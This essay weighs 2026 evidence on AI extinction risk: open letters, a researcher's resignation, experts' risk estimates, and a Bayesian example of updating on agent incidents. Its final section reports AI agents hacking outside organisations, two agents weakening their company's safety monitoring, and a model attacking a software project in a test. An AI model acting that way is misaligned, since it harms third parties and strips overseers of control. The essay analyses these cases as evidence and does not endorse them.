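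In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for an international framework that could deliberately slow development if the risks outpace human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*). The signers included staff who build the systems, whom surveys of conference authors rarely reach. But the call was conditional, so someone who expects oversight to keep up could sign it as a precaution. The total is also hard to interpret without knowing how many employees saw the letter and decided not to sign.

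Several things could have produced the July letter. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed in the preceding weeks that their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Seeing executives' names on the letter may also have reassured staff that signing would not harm their careers. If so, the letter would be very good evidence of opinions staff already held, but rather poor evidence that they had changed their minds.

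Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI because it believed itself to be the only responsible company. His resignation should carry more weight with listeners than a signature on an open letter, because he acted against his own interests by giving up his job.

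Most of the people who then spoke up already knew the subject. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, describes one of them, Paul Christiano, as a longstanding believer in the danger and a co-author of an influential 2016 paper on AI safety. Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. His estimate of the timing may have changed, but he had accepted the basic argument long before.

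The same is true of Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported his estimate for the next ten years alongside Coxon's exit. The Center for AI Safety's September newsletter adds that he judged current models to be low-risk. A few weeks later, Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He had worked on AI safety for years, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the three is clearly a sceptic whom Coxon persuaded.

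Hearing these numbers could still have changed the beliefs of people who said nothing. A young engineer who hears that the head of alignment at a leading company puts the risk above 10% learns what an informed colleague thinks. To find out whether such engineers changed their minds, someone would have had to survey them anonymously in August and again in October.

People with very different beliefs can also sign the same statement. In November 2026 a group of public figures signed one against Anthropic's pursuit of AI that improves itself. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) lists among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, who dismissed fears of AI wiping out humanity in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. The sentence the Institute quotes is about Anthropic's political influence and bid for technological dominance,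 and a person could object to both without expecting human extinction. The Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, also writes that experts agree the race will quickly create uncontrollable systems, but surveys of the field don't show such agreement.

### Hostile reactions and the charge of tribalism

Coxon's critics mostly attacked the lack of detail. Fortune (2026) complained that he had given no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs, and had proposed no legislation. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". The criticism is partly fair, because readers who can't check a claim have to rely on their trust in the speaker. But a former employee may have legal reasons for not publishing internal documents, and his judgement of his employers is some evidence even without them.

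Others suspected the companies. The British science writer Philip Ball called AI extinction a story that the industry itself had imposed, according to the summary of his *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Tsimerman met similar suspicion. His decision to leave mathematics for OpenAI drew harsh criticism, according to Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik*. In Ultracold's *World's Best Mathematicians Discuss AI With Me*, a science reporter noted that talk of danger benefits companies by making their products sound powerful. But she found Tsimerman candid and was a little rattled to hear such concern from a mathematician instead of a company spokesman.

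Tsimerman left her more convinced that governments should regulate AI much more tightly, but still unsure whether it could kill everyone. The dangers she cited as her own reasons for regulation were mostly to the environment and human relationships.

The charge of tribalism is older. In 2023 the security expert Bruce Schneier republished an essay he wrote with Nathan Sanders that sorted the AI debate into competing factions. Schneier on Security (2023) links the faction that fears extinction to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in moral decisions, and to wealthy supporters such as Elon Musk and the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. On this account, people who believe they are reasoning about AI are repeating their group's ideology.

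Signatories who share friends and funders are not independent sources, so their many similar warnings deserve less weight than the same number of independent ones. The same is true of sceptics who share an employer or a department. But where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Shared friends and funders also explain Hinton's and Bengio's concern badly, since they had spent their careers outside that community and among colleagues who mostly didn't share the worry.

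*Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) describes how 42 British mathematicians wrote to the society's president in September. Ben Green anticipates the objection that the danger is self-interested hype from AI companies, and replies that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast the technology is moving. The mathematician Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

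Excluding people with industry ties removes one reason for distrust. But the mathematicians' expertise mainly helps them judge the claim about capability, since they know better than most people how hard a theorem is and therefore how impressive it is that a machine proved it. It gives them no advantage in predicting whether the machine will pursue goals of its own or whether companies will keep control of it.

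### The 2026 incidents as evidence

In 2026 AI companies supplied something like the examples from current systems that many sceptics had asked for. The agents that BetaKit mentions attacked outside organisations without explicit instructions. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to a Fortune report on the latest four.

These cases are better evidence than a thought experiment about an AI chief executive because they involved systems that companies were using or testing, and the organisations affected could confirm part of what happened. They are also harder to dismiss as advertising when they expose a company to embarrassment and regulation. But the companies chose what to publish, and outsiders can't tell in what share of their tasks agents behave this way.

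People can agree on what an agent did and disagree about why. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had described two agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A sceptic may see an ordinary bug, in which a program tries too hard to finish its job and engineers then fix it. A worried researcher may reply that over-persistence is what one would expect if the instrumental argument is right.

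The incidents also bear on Mitchell's doubt. The UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 investigation of one of its own tests found that a model attacked a real software project, although the same model, when asked separately, often said that doing so would be harmful. Its ability to recognise harm did not reliably stop it from causing harm, which weakens the idea that good judgement about values comes automatically with ability. But the institute had switched off some safeguards for the test, and newer models from the same company attacked less often, as we would expect if LeCun is right that such problems get corrected gradually.

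How much a researcher should update depends on which of these readings they accept. Suppose two researchers each give the goals claim a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. One thinks incidents like these are four times as likely if the claim is true, so the odds should rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. The other thinks buggy but harmless tools would cause nearly as many incidents and puts the ratio at 1.2, so the odds should rise only to 1.2 to 4, or about 23%. Both have taken the evidence seriously. If each also gives the capability claim a 50% chance, and catastrophe a 20% chance if both claims are true, the first researcher's overall estimate rises from 2% to 5% and the second's from 2% to 2.3%.

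Known individual reactions differed. Gowers read details of the Hugging Face incident and found them disturbing. Jerry Kaplan, an American AI entrepreneur and author, had also considered that year's incidents, but he still thought that those who predict doom are wrong and that the real risks lie elsewhere (Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*).

Nobody has published a measurement of how the incidents affected machine learning researchers' beliefs. The Expert Survey's latest results are from 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026, before the summer's disclosures. The focus groups that reacted with horror to the Hugging Face incident consisted of members of the public. The July letter and the September statements came after the first disclosures, but the people who signed or made them had many other reasons to come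 forward.
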